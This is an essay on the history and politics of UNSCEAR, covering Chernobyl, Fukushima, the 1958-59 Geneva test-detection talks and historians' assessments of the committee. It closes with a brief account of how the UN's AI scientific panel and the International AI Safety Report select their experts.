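The iodine was the main danger to the public. The thyroid gland concentrates iodine, and because a child's thyroid is small, the same glass of contaminated milk gives it a larger dose than it gives an adult's. In 1992 doctors in Belarus reported a sharp rise in childhood thyroid cancer, which some Western specialists at first attributed to more thorough screening. By 2000 the committee accepted a figure of about 1,800 cases among people exposed as children. By 2008 the number had passed 6,000, and the committee attributed a large part of them to iodine in milk, as the United Nations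 recorded that autumn. The committee found no consistent evidence that radiation from the accident had caused other illness in the general population.

Russia had inherited the Soviet seat, but Belarus and Ukraine did not become members until 2011. They therefore had no say in adopting the findings of 2000 or 2008, although doctors in one of them had discovered the most important effect. All three governments joined the Chernobyl Forum, which also included several UN agencies. In 2005 the forum estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Greenpeace replied the next year with an estimate of about 93,000 cancer deaths.

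Ukraine continued to ask for changes after it became a member. The Delegation of Ukraine to the UN (2021) offered to help "update and consolidate" some of the committee's findings on nuclear accidents. It also complained that the secretariat still used Soviet-era place names, and asked for "Chornobyl" instead of "Chernobyl". By 2024 the committee was using the Ukrainian spelling in its annual report.

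### The Polish dissent

Zbigniew Jaworowski, who represented Poland and had chaired the committee in the early 1980s, thought regulators greatly exaggerated the danger of small doses. He objected to the linear no-threshold assumption. Regulators commonly put the risk of fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert. Multiplying that by the 600,000 person-sieverts from Chernobyl gives 30,000 deaths, most of them among people who received less radiation from the accident than from natural sources.

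In *UNSCEAR Back on the Job*, Jaworowski (2003) argued that recent research had discredited the model, that rules based on it cost society enormous sums, and that small doses might do some good. He pointed to black rats in Kerala, India, which had lived for 800 to 1,000 generations with natural radiation of up to 400 millisieverts a year and showed no ill effects. The rats are weak evidence about people, because a survey of wild animals could easily miss a small rise in cancer, which mostly develops late in life.

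He also described the committee's findings selectively. In *Physics Today*, an American magazine for physicists, he said the committee had found "practically no adverse radiation effects" among the people exposed to Chernobyl's fallout, but he left out the 1,800 thyroid cancers.

The committee never adopted Jaworowski's position, but it moved towards him on some points. In 1994 it published a review of the evidence for adaptive responses, in which a small dose makes cells more resistant to a later one. In 2010 it listed this effect among several mechanisms that might raise or lower the risk of cancer. Jaworowski also noticed that the members were becoming wary of adding up tiny doses over huge populations. The committee had published calculations of the number of victims from low doses in 1958, but by 2012 it was advising against them, according to the United Nations.

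### The budget crisis of 2002

In 2002 the committee nearly stopped working for lack of money. Its budget came through the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which had been cutting it for several years. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) put the combined budget for 2002 and 2003 at $674,000, about half the level of a decade earlier. Over the same decade, funding for outside consultants fell from $180,000 to about $26,000. The committee cancelled its 2002 session and planned to meet only once in two years.

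Jaworowski told the magazine that this was a punishment for the Chernobyl findings of 2000, but the allowance for consultants had already fallen to $52,000 in the budget for 2000 and 2001, which the General Assembly passed before the committee adopted those findings. Two more ordinary explanations are that the whole United Nations was saving money and that the committee's secretariat had no head when officials negotiated the budget. Joyce Lipsztein of Brazil, who chaired the committee, said that politicians might not always like its conclusions, but she complained of a lack of support from UNEP and did not allege a reprisal.

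The committee recovered because governments intervened. Brazil planned to raise the matter in the General Assembly, and at the end of 2002 the Assembly urged UNEP to review and strengthen the committee's funding. The members met again in January 2003.

The money troubles later returned. UNSCEAR told the Assembly that in 2024 the United Nations released only 60 per cent of the committee's budget for costs other than staff, and that sixteen member states paid for their own delegates' travel. Three planned evaluations had not started because the secretariat lacked resources. The first volume of the 2024 scientific report is dated December 2025, about nineteen months after the members approved its contents. A government could exploit this dependence on money to weaken the committee without disputing any of its findings.

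### Fukushima and the Belgian delegation

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. More than 80 experts worked without pay on the committee's assessment, and the delegations discussed the draft in Vienna in May 2013.

The Belgian delegates were indignant. Molitor (2013), in *Shocked UNSCEAR members in Belgium protest*, described the dispute for the Belgian broadcaster RTBF after the head of the delegation, Hans Vanmarcke, had shared his critical impressions with Belgium's association for radiation protection. Molitor sided with the Belgians and quoted none of their opponents, so his article is better evidence of the Belgians' objections than of why other delegates disagreed. The English translation is by an officer of a doctors' organisation that campaigns against nuclear power.

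The Belgian delegates thought the draft's average doses hid higher doses among residents and among the tens of thousands of plant workers. The Japanese government and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had refused to disclose some details, and doctors had examined people's thyroids too late to detect certain effects. The delegates also objected that the analysis excluded harm to fetuses and hereditary harm from the start. They thought a separate study of children, prepared by an American team, had dismissed relevant research in the same way.

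The Belgians were mainly concerned with doses below 100 millisieverts. According to Molitor, representatives of several countries wanted to convey that no health effects should be expected below that level. The Belgians cited studies that had found effects between 10 and 100 millisieverts, including cancer, heart disease and cataracts. Molitor added that international recommendations limit public exposure to 1 millisievert a year. That argument is weaker, because regulators set the limit as a precaution and not on the basis of observed illness at that dose.

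Much of the dispute turned on the word "discernible". According to the draft, doses had been too low to produce a discernible effect, which is different from producing none. In 2025 the committee estimated, from the survivors of the atomic bombings in Japan, that a dose of 100 millisieverts to 10,000 people causes 30 to 70 extra deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph). The estimate appears in *Итоги 72-й сессии Научного комитета по действию атомной радиации (НКДАР) ООН*, an account of the 72nd session's results by Russian delegates Аклеев (Akleyev), Азизова (Azizova) and colleagues (2025). Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each of the roughly 300,000 people in Koriyama, a city in the affected area, received 10 millisieverts. If the risk is proportional to dose, the city would have 90 to 210 extra deaths from these cancers.

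About a quarter of the city's people, or 75,000, would die of cancer anyway. That number would typically vary by about 240 up or down by chance, and by much more because of differences in smoking between cities. No study could detect the extra deaths, so the committee could truthfully write that it expected no discernible increase. The Belgians had equally good reason to fear that the public would take this to mean no increase at all.

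The delegations did not divide along Cold War lines. Molitor named experts from Russia, Belarus, the United States, Poland and Argentina as the main source of the reassuring view. The Belarusians took this view even though their country had suffered more from Chernobyl than almost any other. British and Australian delegates supported the Belgians, while those from China, India, Germany and Sweden kept quiet. Molitor suspected that national interests in nuclear power had some influence, though Belgium itself got about half its electricity from reactors.

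### How the committee responded

The Belgians threatened not to sign the report, and some thought of walking out. Because the committee works by consensus, the threat not to sign was in effect a threat to object formally. They were offered a revised draft that would include their objections and those of other delegates. Molitor warned that the secretariat and the rapporteurs controlled the final wording, so the Belgians would have to watch it closely. He also reported that at an earlier session a Belgian expert had written a letter about an Argentine delegate's conflicts of interest, and that the committee had refused to mention the letter in the minutes.

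In public the committee appeared united. Its chairman, Carl-Magnus Larsson, said that the report had "the full confidence of the Committee", even though he came from Australia, one of the countries that Molitor counted on the Belgian side. The UN Information Service, which reported his statement, added that the members had recommended some changes to the draft. In the autumn Larsson told the General Assembly that the committee had agreed on its conclusions. It is unclear which passages, if any, changed because of the Belgians.

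They did not change the main conclusion. According to a summary by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the committee expected neither a large number of thyroid cancers like those after Chernobyl nor an identifiable rise in other childhood cancers in the version published in April 2014. But it acknowledged that the risk of thyroid cancer might in theory have risen among the most exposed children.

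Belgium kept its standing in the committee after the protest. Vanmarcke became chairman a few years later, and another Belgian, Sarah Baatout, chaired the 2024 and 2025 sessions.

Critics outside the committee were harsher. Anand Grover, the UN special rapporteur on the right to health, rejected what he took to be the committee's message, that "there is nothing to worry about", according to the Japan Times' *Human rights experts rap U.N. report on Fukushima radiation* (2013). Keith Baverstock, a former radiation adviser to the World Health Organization, told BCCJ Acumen (2015), the magazine of the British Chamber of Commerce in Japan, that governments with important nuclear power programmes had nominated most of the members and also paid for the committee. He also said the committee had chosen the lowest of several estimates of the radioactivity released, which came from a Japanese government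 agency.

Baverstock's second point matters less than it seems, because the committee based people's doses on measurements of radioactivity on the ground where it had them. The estimated release mattered mainly for people who had left before anyone could take measurements. His point about the governments is harder to answer. Human Rights Now, a Tokyo campaign group, pointed out that Japan had given the committee $863,000 in February 2014, two months before the report came out. That was more than the committee's budget for 2002 and 2003. The members had agreed on the findings the previous May, so the money cannot have bought them, but a body assessing an accident in Japan would have looked more independent without it. The Assembly adopted its annual resolution on the committee without a vote that autumn, despite the objections in Human Rights Now's *Civil Society groups request revision of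 the recent United Nations Scientific Committee* (2014).

The committee broadly confirmed its first assessment in its 2020/2021 update. It still expected no discernible rise in cancer from the radiation, and it attributed the many thyroid cancers found in Fukushima's children to sensitive ultrasound screening, which detects tumours that might never have caused symptoms. By February 2025 the screening programme had found 350 suspected cases, and surgeons had confirmed 293. In 1992 Western specialists had wrongly offered the same explanation for thyroid cancers in Belarus, but the children near Chernobyl had received far larger thyroid doses.

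On doses below 100 millisieverts, later research has supported the Belgians' view over Jaworowski's. In 2025 the committee approved a review of studies published since its 2006 report. According to the Russian delegates, the review found stronger evidence than before that low doses cause some cancers, and that for many types the risk appeared proportional to dose. This does not rule out a threshold at still lower doses, but the evidence has largely supported the model that Jaworowski expected to collapse. The Belgians' claim about heart disease remains unsettled. The committee found a raised risk of circulatory disease after radiation exposure but considered its size uncertain below about 500 millisieverts.

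### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when both states were members of the committee. The committee met in May as planned, partly online because of the pandemic. *Итоги 69-й сессии Научного комитета по действию атомной радиации (НКДАР) ООН* (Аклеев, Азизова and colleagues, 2022) records that all 31 members took part, with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, China and Egypt joining by video. Representatives of Russia and Ukraine made statements at the opening, and the delegations then discussed the drafts on the agenda, including one on cancer after radiotherapy.

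The two delegations also attended the 2024 and 2025 sessions, and the committee approved two scientific annexes at each. One of the 2024 annexes, on cancers that develop after radiotherapy, had drawn 1,083 comments from 18 countries and several outside reviewers. The experts dealt with 1,040 of them before the session, left 43 for discussion and classed none as critical, according to Аклеев, Азизова and colleagues (2024) in *Итоги 71-й сессии Научного комитета по действию атомной радиации (НКДАР) ООН*. The Russian delegates described the atmosphere as creative and friendly. They work for state institutes and had reason to show that Russia was not isolated, but the committee's own report for 2024 confirms that it adopted both annexes.

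Absences in these years had other causes. Iran and Sudan missed the June 2025 session, which coincided with Israel's war against Iran and with Sudan's civil war. In her opening remarks, the chair discussed a cut of about 20 per cent in the UN budget, which had already delayed a study of radiation and the eye.

Political disputes mostly stayed at the General Assembly in New York. In October 2022, during the Assembly's first debate on the committee after the invasion, several speakers stressed the committee's independence. Japan, Iran, Britain and Argentina used their right of reply at that meeting, according to the United Nations, but Russia and Ukraine did not. Two years later, the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which handles the subject, again approved the annual resolution without a vote (EnPress Publisher, *Fourth Committee Considers Effects of Atomic Radiation*, 2024).

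Both sides had something to lose from a break. An American led the expert group behind the 2025 cancer review, which drew heavily on long-term studies of Russians exposed to radiation, including nuclear workers. The review would have had less evidence on small doses received over many years without those studies, and Russian scientists would have had no say in how the committee interpreted their work if Russia had no delegation.

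The calm is still weak evidence that the system works. Radiotherapy and natural radiation have nothing to do with the war, so neither government had a reason to argue over the drafts. A harder case would be an accident at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops have occupied since March 2022. The committee would then need measurements from the occupied site, and the two delegations might dispute both the doses and which government had the right to report them.

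### What a dissenting delegation can do

| Option | Cost to the delegation | Cost to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Send written comments on a draft | Staff time, and the risk that editors treat an objection as a matter of wording | More work for the experts |
| Ask for a vote or a recorded reservation | Everyone sees how few members agree with it | Governments can quote the split |
| Refuse consent | Blame for holding up findings that it mostly accepts | Delay, or vaguer wording |
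| Speak to the press | The trust of colleagues | Doubt about the agreed text |
| Complain in the General Assembly | Its diplomats take over from its scientists | Pressure to bargain over science |
| Withhold data or money | Poorer estimates for its own population | Gaps and late reports |
| Leave | Any say in the next report | The loss of its data and of a claim to speak for all sides |

No state has left the committee since it was set up in 1955, although successor states now hold some of the seats. Most members would lose more than they gained by leaving, because the committee would carry on and other governments would continue to use its reports.

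Withholding data is much easier, and it need not look like dissent. The committee asked all 193 UN members for figures on public exposure, but only 26 had answered by the first deadline in September 2021, and 61 by the end of 2023. Answering is voluntary, and some of the countries that had not replied by May 2022 had large populations. Some governments may have had no figures, or no staff to compile them, but one that did not want to share its data would have looked the same.

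Refusing consent is a small delegation's strongest source of leverage, but it works mainly as a threat. The Belgians could not outvote Russia and the United States together, but they got an offer of revisions by threatening to withhold consent. Carrying out the threat would have delayed the dose estimates that people in Fukushima were waiting for. A state that cared less about the report, or wanted it to fail, would have had little to lose by refusing.

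A recorded reservation would have suited the Belgians better. The committee could have published its conclusion with a note that one delegation considered the evidence of harm between 10 and 100 millisieverts stronger than the text implied. Officials would have learned which point specialists disagreed on. The committee would have looked less united, as it had when it printed the votes of 1958.

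## What explains the agreement, and what it was worth

In 1958 the delegates of fifteen governments agreed on how much radiation came from fallout and on a range for the number of possible victims. The votes and the published text show that they agreed, but not that evidence persuaded them. They could also have signed because the text committed them to nothing or because it suited all their governments. Even if the evidence did persuade them, they could still have been wrong, and only later research could show that.

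### Why the delegates signed

Radiation scientists already agreed on a good deal before the committee met. They used the same units and read many of the same journals. The US Federal Radiation Council, in an early report that EPA (2015) republished, found the recommendations of the ICRP, its American counterpart and the US National Academy of Sciences "in rather close agreement". Those bodies were mostly Western, so the overlap between Soviet and American measurements of strontium-90 is better evidence here. Common methods explain the agreement on doses well but explain less about the estimates of harm, because scientists with the same training disagreed about thresholds even within one country.

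The narrow mandate also mattered, and the June session comes close to an experiment showing this. The same people adopted the scientific text unanimously but split ten to three over whether to call for an end to tests. If the General Assembly had asked them for advice on testing, they would probably have disagreed about the doses and casualty figures too, since each side would have wanted numbers that supported its advice.

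Neutral members did less to bring about agreement than one might expect. The text that settled the dispute over tests came from Belgium, a NATO member, while the draft from neutral India failed. There is also no sign that the delegations needed a broker to agree on the dose table.

Loose wording probably explains much of the agreement on the estimates of harm, because the ranges were wide enough for both a sceptic and an alarmed delegate to accept. It does not seem to explain all of the agreement, since the delegates also accepted single values. In the extracts that the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee reprinted, past tests give the reproductive organs 10 millirem over 30 years, and short-lived debris on the ground adds about half a millirem a year.

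The agreement also survived when one of the ranges narrowed. In 1962 the committee replaced its estimate of the dose that doubles the mutation rate, 10 to 100 rads, with separate estimates of 15 to 30 rads for a dose received all at once and 100 rads or more for one received slowly. The delegations' continued agreement suggests that the width of the original range was not the only reason they had agreed.

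A shared wish among the nuclear powers to calm the public through the committee cannot explain why Soviet delegates accepted the American dose estimates. Washington and London wanted calm, but Moscow did not, at least about fallout, as Valerian Zorin's use of the casualty estimates showed. Soviet delegates would have gained by calling the American estimates too low. However, all three governments had reason to keep quiet about their own test sites and weapons plants, and the committee's findings on local contamination were thin.

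### The Geneva Conference of Experts

Scientists from the two blocs agreed on another nuclear question that summer, and their agreement lasted less than five months.

The United States wanted a way to detect secret nuclear tests before it signed a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed that experts work out the technical side. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed to the talks in May. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the two sides misunderstood each other from the start, with the Soviets seeing the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty and the Americans seeing them as a test of whether a treaty was possible.

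The conference opened on 1 July with scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) notes that the three American delegates were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a chairman whom both camps could regard as neutral. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the American delegates would treat detection as a purely scientific matter and need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

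The experts soon agreed that they could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from sound waves, radio signals and debris. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, and so does an earthquake. The only accepted way to tell them apart was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station first moves up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. When the signal is weak, background tremors hide that first movement.

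How many stations the world needed therefore depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations would take care of underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise, and both sides accepted a version of it:

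- There would be 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships.
- The network would identify at least 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. According to the CIA, it would also locate them to within about five miles.
- Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would remain indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, in the words of the report that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quoted. Inspectors would have to visit such sites.

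The lower figure for the doubtful earthquakes was the Soviet estimate and the higher one was the American, so the experts had done as UNSCEAR did and printed both. They left open who would decide when to send inspectors. They also had very little evidence, because only one contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons.

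### The American data of 1959

In October 1958, just before a moratorium began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, now the chief American negotiator on a test ban, told Tsarapkin that the explosions had produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed. The network would therefore identify 90 per cent of events only from about 20 kilotons upward. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like five-kiloton explosions, instead of 20 to 100.

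The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American experts in 1958, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. American scientists also tried to save the system. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), a panel met the day after Wadsworth's announcement to look for ways to strengthen it without adding manned posts. The panel later recommended 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten.

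Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, made matters worse by calculating that a country could set off a bomb in a huge underground cavity and weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet negotiators asked why a government that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat.

For months the Soviet Union refused to discuss the new measurements. It agreed in November 1959, and seismologists from both sides met again in Geneva. The Soviet experts argued that the American seismographs did not meet the 1958 specification. Fisk answered that no existing instrument did, including the Soviet ones. The Soviets wanted to leave out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the structure of the earth's interior weakens the waves, and the Americans wanted to keep them. For the largest underground test, the Soviets calculated a magnitude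 of 5.1 and the Americans 4.8.

That matters because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. A one-unit drop means waves a tenth the size and roughly ten times as many earthquakes. The Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviets proposed M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The table compares their results with those from formulas that Richards and Zavales take from studies published in 1981 and 1992.

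| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Later formula, Nevada | Later formula, main Soviet test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The two sides nearly agreed about large explosions and disagreed most about small ones, where they had the least data. At one kiloton they differed by 0.55 magnitude units, which corresponds to about three and a half times as many earthquakes. That accounts for nearly all the difference between the American estimate of 25,000 earthquakes a year larger than a one-kiloton explosion and the first Soviet estimate of 7,400. The Soviets then lowered their estimate to 3,000.

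The talks ended in December without a common conclusion. The participants attached to their report one annex of agreed improvements and three giving the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations. Barth found in the meeting records that the scientists' positions matched their nationalities completely. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed a ban. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress disagreement.

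Later research showed that both delegations were partly wrong. For a small explosion in Nevada, the correct magnitude was about halfway between the values the two formulas gave. The Soviet experts were wrong to dismiss the cavity theory, which experiments with chemical explosives soon supported, though the effect was smaller than 300-fold. But Romney's estimate of 100 to 500 doubtful earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China was much too high. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network would have performed about ten times better than the United States was asking for in 1963. The experts' unanimous report, which rested on one explosion and a British compromise, was thus more accurate than the American revision that overturned it.

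### Why the fallout figures lasted

The Geneva experts did not stay in agreement, although they had nearly everything that might explain UNSCEAR's success. They shared a discipline, and in 1959 both delegations cited the same two Californian authorities on magnitude. Their task was technical. They also had a convenient range and a broker, Penney, who came from a NATO country, as the Belgians did.

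At Geneva, however, the scientific figures affected what governments would have to concede. The more earthquakes could be mistaken for bomb tests, the more foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would have to admit, and it regarded inspection as a cover for spying. By 1961 the United States was asking for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was offering three. The committee's fallout figures required no such concessions, and even if it had doubled its estimate of leukaemia, no government would have had to close a test site or open one to foreigners.

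The data also came from different sources. Only the United States had carried out contained underground nuclear tests, so the Soviet experts had to either accept American measurements or find fault with them. The Western experts were just as suspicious, and in 1958 they had refused to rely on stations with local staff because someone could reverse a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. Fallout, by contrast, fell around the world, and a Swedish or Indian laboratory could measure it without American or Soviet permission. But UNSCEAR too had few agreed figures for areas close to the test sites, where the testing government controlled access.

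Of the two differences, how much the Soviets would give up by accepting the evidence seems to have mattered more. The Oak Ridge finding that mice suffer fewer mutations from a slow dose was also new evidence from an American government laboratory, and it favoured the American side in the argument over tests. Yet UNSCEAR took it into account in its separate doubling doses of 1962. Other laboratories could repeat an experiment on mice, which helped. But a Soviet delegate gave up very little by accepting the result, whereas accepting the Hardtack II evidence would have meant more inspections or no treaty.

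The experts signed their report in August 1958 with a treaty already in view, so high stakes alone did not prevent agreement. The agreement broke down when one side produced evidence that the other could not check and had too much at stake to accept. The report was also hard to revise. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet experts, treated it as binding because his government wanted to build a treaty on it. UNSCEAR, by contrast, expected to revise its estimates and had a continuing committee to do so.

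Two cases cannot separate these causes cleanly, but they support a modest account of the UNSCEAR agreement. Delegations agreed on doses because many countries could gather the evidence for themselves. On the number of victims, the evidence set the outer limits, and conditional wording made agreement possible within them. The mandate protected both kinds of finding by making them easy to accept.

### The historians' criticisms

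Several historians have a lower opinion of the committee. Soraya Boudia argues that political leaders used international expertise on radiation to restore public trust, and that a study let them put off the test ban campaigners wanted. The record supports her account of the leaders' motives. Lindee and colleagues describe how American officials publicly called for more data on some hazards, however strong the existing data were. A committee whose report was not due until July 1958 suited that practice.

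It is harder to show that the study delayed a ban. The Eisenhower administration had rejected a moratorium in June 1954, before the committee existed. It stopped testing in late 1958, more because of the agreement on detection than because of the fallout report. The committee may have relieved some public pressure before then, but no particular test clearly depended on its existence.

Néstor Herran emphasises surveillance. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) connects the committee with the networks that the superpowers built in the late 1940s to detect each other's explosions from radioactive debris. He has also argued that surveillance ambitions, and a wish to play down joint research on fallout, shaped the committee's design. The United States had a use for more monitoring stations. In March 1958 a working group told the President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) that the American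 detection system, designed to watch the Soviet Union, could miss a test of a few hundred kilotons, and possibly even a megaton, in remote areas elsewhere.

This motive does not discredit the measurements, because someone who wants to learn about a foreign bomb from its debris needs accurate readings. An intelligence service is more likely to withhold results than to falsify them, so Herran's argument gives more reason to suspect omissions from the report than to doubt its figures.

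The charge of playing down fallout fits the American government better than it fits the committee. Lindee and colleagues recall that in 1954 Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission called the Bravo fallout "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". Four years later the American delegate accepted paragraph 54's warning about unknown hazards. Henry Cabot Lodge's telegrams suggest that the committee was not an effective means of reassurance.

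Jacob Hamblin's *A Dispassionate and Objective Effort* (2007) examines the American academy's 1956 report in detail and criticises it. According to a summary of the article by the blogger Majia (2012), the Atomic Energy Commission controlled the academy's access to classified information and to the media, and indirectly controlled a popular version of the report in *Scientific American*. UNSCEAR's dose estimates closely resembled the academy's, so any bias in the American data could have passed into the international report without any Soviet or Indian delegate noticing.

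Toshihiro Higuchi makes a broader objection. As Lindee and colleagues present his work, the early standards for fallout reflected British and American dominance, and scientists, diplomats and citizens elsewhere disputed the idea that a given amount was "permissible". Secrecy and scientific uncertainty left the field "unstable, contingent, and prone to conflicts". This objection applies more to bodies that set limits than to UNSCEAR, which never declared any amount of fallout permissible. But it is a fair reason not to treat the committee's agreement as the end of the scientific argument, since geneticists were revising an important assumption within six months.

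The committee's defenders have mostly been officials. The phrase "impartial, dispassionate and scientific" comes from a message by Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, according to UN News' *UN committee that seeks to make world safe from radiation celebrates 50th birthday*, although Lindee and colleagues attribute it to Hans Blix. Blix said that many safe uses of radiation require standards that everyone accepts, and that the committee had played a key part in developing them. At the same celebration, Werner Burkart of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that the committee's early reports had provided the scientific foundation for the treaties against atmospheric tests (IAEA 2006).

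Burkart's claim is half right. The reports gave governments an agreed reason to stop contaminating the air, but they did not force governments to stop, since the first report came out five years before the 1963 treaty. Barth gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis. Governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where they could detect them. They left out underground tests because the seismology talks, in which their experts had argued about those tests, had failed.

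### Were the findings right?

UNSCEAR's figures can be checked against the June 1956 reports of the American academy and Britain's Medical Research Council. Both bodies had worked without Soviet members, so a large difference between their figures and UNSCEAR's could have been a sign of political bargaining.

| | American academy, 1956 | British council, 1956 | UNSCEAR, 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose that doubles the mutation rate | Probably 30–80 roentgens | 30–80 roentgens | 10–100 rads |
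| Natural dose to the reproductive organs in 30 years | 4.3 roentgens | About 3 roentgens | About 3 rem |
| Dose from fallout in 30 years | About 0.1 roentgen if tests continued | 0.026 roentgen if tests continued | 0.01 rem from past tests alone |

For these purposes, a roentgen, a rad and a rem are about the same. The academy warned that its fallout figure could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, a range that easily includes the British figure. The reports were also close on inherited disease. The academy put the share of births with defects of genetic origin at 2 per cent, and UNSCEAR put the share that depended on mutation at between 1 and 4 per cent.

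Adding Soviet, Indian and Egyptian delegates widened one or two ranges but changed little else. That is good evidence that the committee did not bargain over its figures, but weaker evidence that the figures were correct, because the American, British and UNSCEAR reports were not independent. Shields Warren worked on the American report and W. V. Mayneord on the British one, and both then represented their governments on UNSCEAR. All three groups also used some of the same measurements.

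Later research is a better test, and it broadly supports the leukaemia estimate. The 1958 working paper's figure of 22.5 cases per million people per rem would be about 52 if the risk lasted for life, and the ICRP's 2007 figure was equivalent to about 42. The paper's calculation that carbon-14 would deliver 60 to 75 per cent of the eventual genetic dose from past tests was also right. In later assessments, UNSCEAR attributed about 70 per cent of the average person's total dose from atmospheric testing to carbon-14.

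The higher estimates of genetic risk have held up less well. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* shows that by 1962 American specialists thought slow exposure caused only a quarter to a sixth as many mutations as the same dose received quickly. UNSCEAR has since settled on a doubling dose of about 100 rads for slow exposure, the top of its original range. Studies of more than 70,000 children of the atomic bomb survivors have found no clear increase in inherited disease.

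The committee's largest scientific mistake was to count leukaemia, bone tumours and genetic defects but mention "other malignant changes" only in passing. Cancers of the breast, lung, colon and other organs usually take longer to appear than leukaemia, and in 1958 only thirteen years had passed since Hiroshima. By current estimates, a whole-body dose that causes about four cases of leukaemia in a population also causes 30 to 70 deaths from solid cancers. The omission therefore matters little for strontium but a good deal for caesium. Diplomacy does not seem to have caused it, because the American and British reports had also concentrated on leukaemia and heredity.

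Secrecy is the more likely cause of another failure. In its chapter on environmental contamination, the committee wrote that doses from radioactive waste and accidents were then "negligible". This may have been true for the average person on earth, but from 1949 to 1956 the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, had dumped waste into the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water. In September 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. Andrei Lebedinsky may well have known of these events through his institute, but he could not have released the measurements on his own authority, and no other delegation had the figures to challenge the committee's claim. Studies of about 30,000 people from the Techa villages have since provided some of the best evidence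 on what small doses do over many years.

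## How AI assessment bodies choose their experts today

Two international bodies now assess the evidence on AI for governments. Unlike UNSCEAR, neither is made up of national delegations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government started, has a chair and a team of writers, and government nominees advise them. China has taken part in both. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership and declined to back the latest edition of the safety report.

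### The rules of the UN panel

The General Assembly set up the panel on 26 August 2025, without a vote, in resolution 79/325. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) sets out the rules. The members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel, like UNSCEAR, can make technical findings but not recommendations. The Assembly also confined the panel to non-military uses of AI, whereas it created UNSCEAR because of weapons tests.

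In September 2025, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, invited anyone to apply for the unpaid, three-year posts. By the end of October, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries had applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Staff of the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, and Guterres submitted forty names to the Assembly.

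The resolution required him to balance expertise, geography and gender, and to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. He could pick no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and nobody who worked for the United Nations. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might bias them. Once appointed, they promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

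A government could therefore nominate someone but was not guaranteed a seat. When the General Assembly set up UNSCEAR in 1955, it chose the member countries, and each country could send whomever it liked.

During the negotiations, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. There was much wider agreement on protecting the panel from the big technology companies.

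### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States asked for a recorded vote on the forty names. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not take part.

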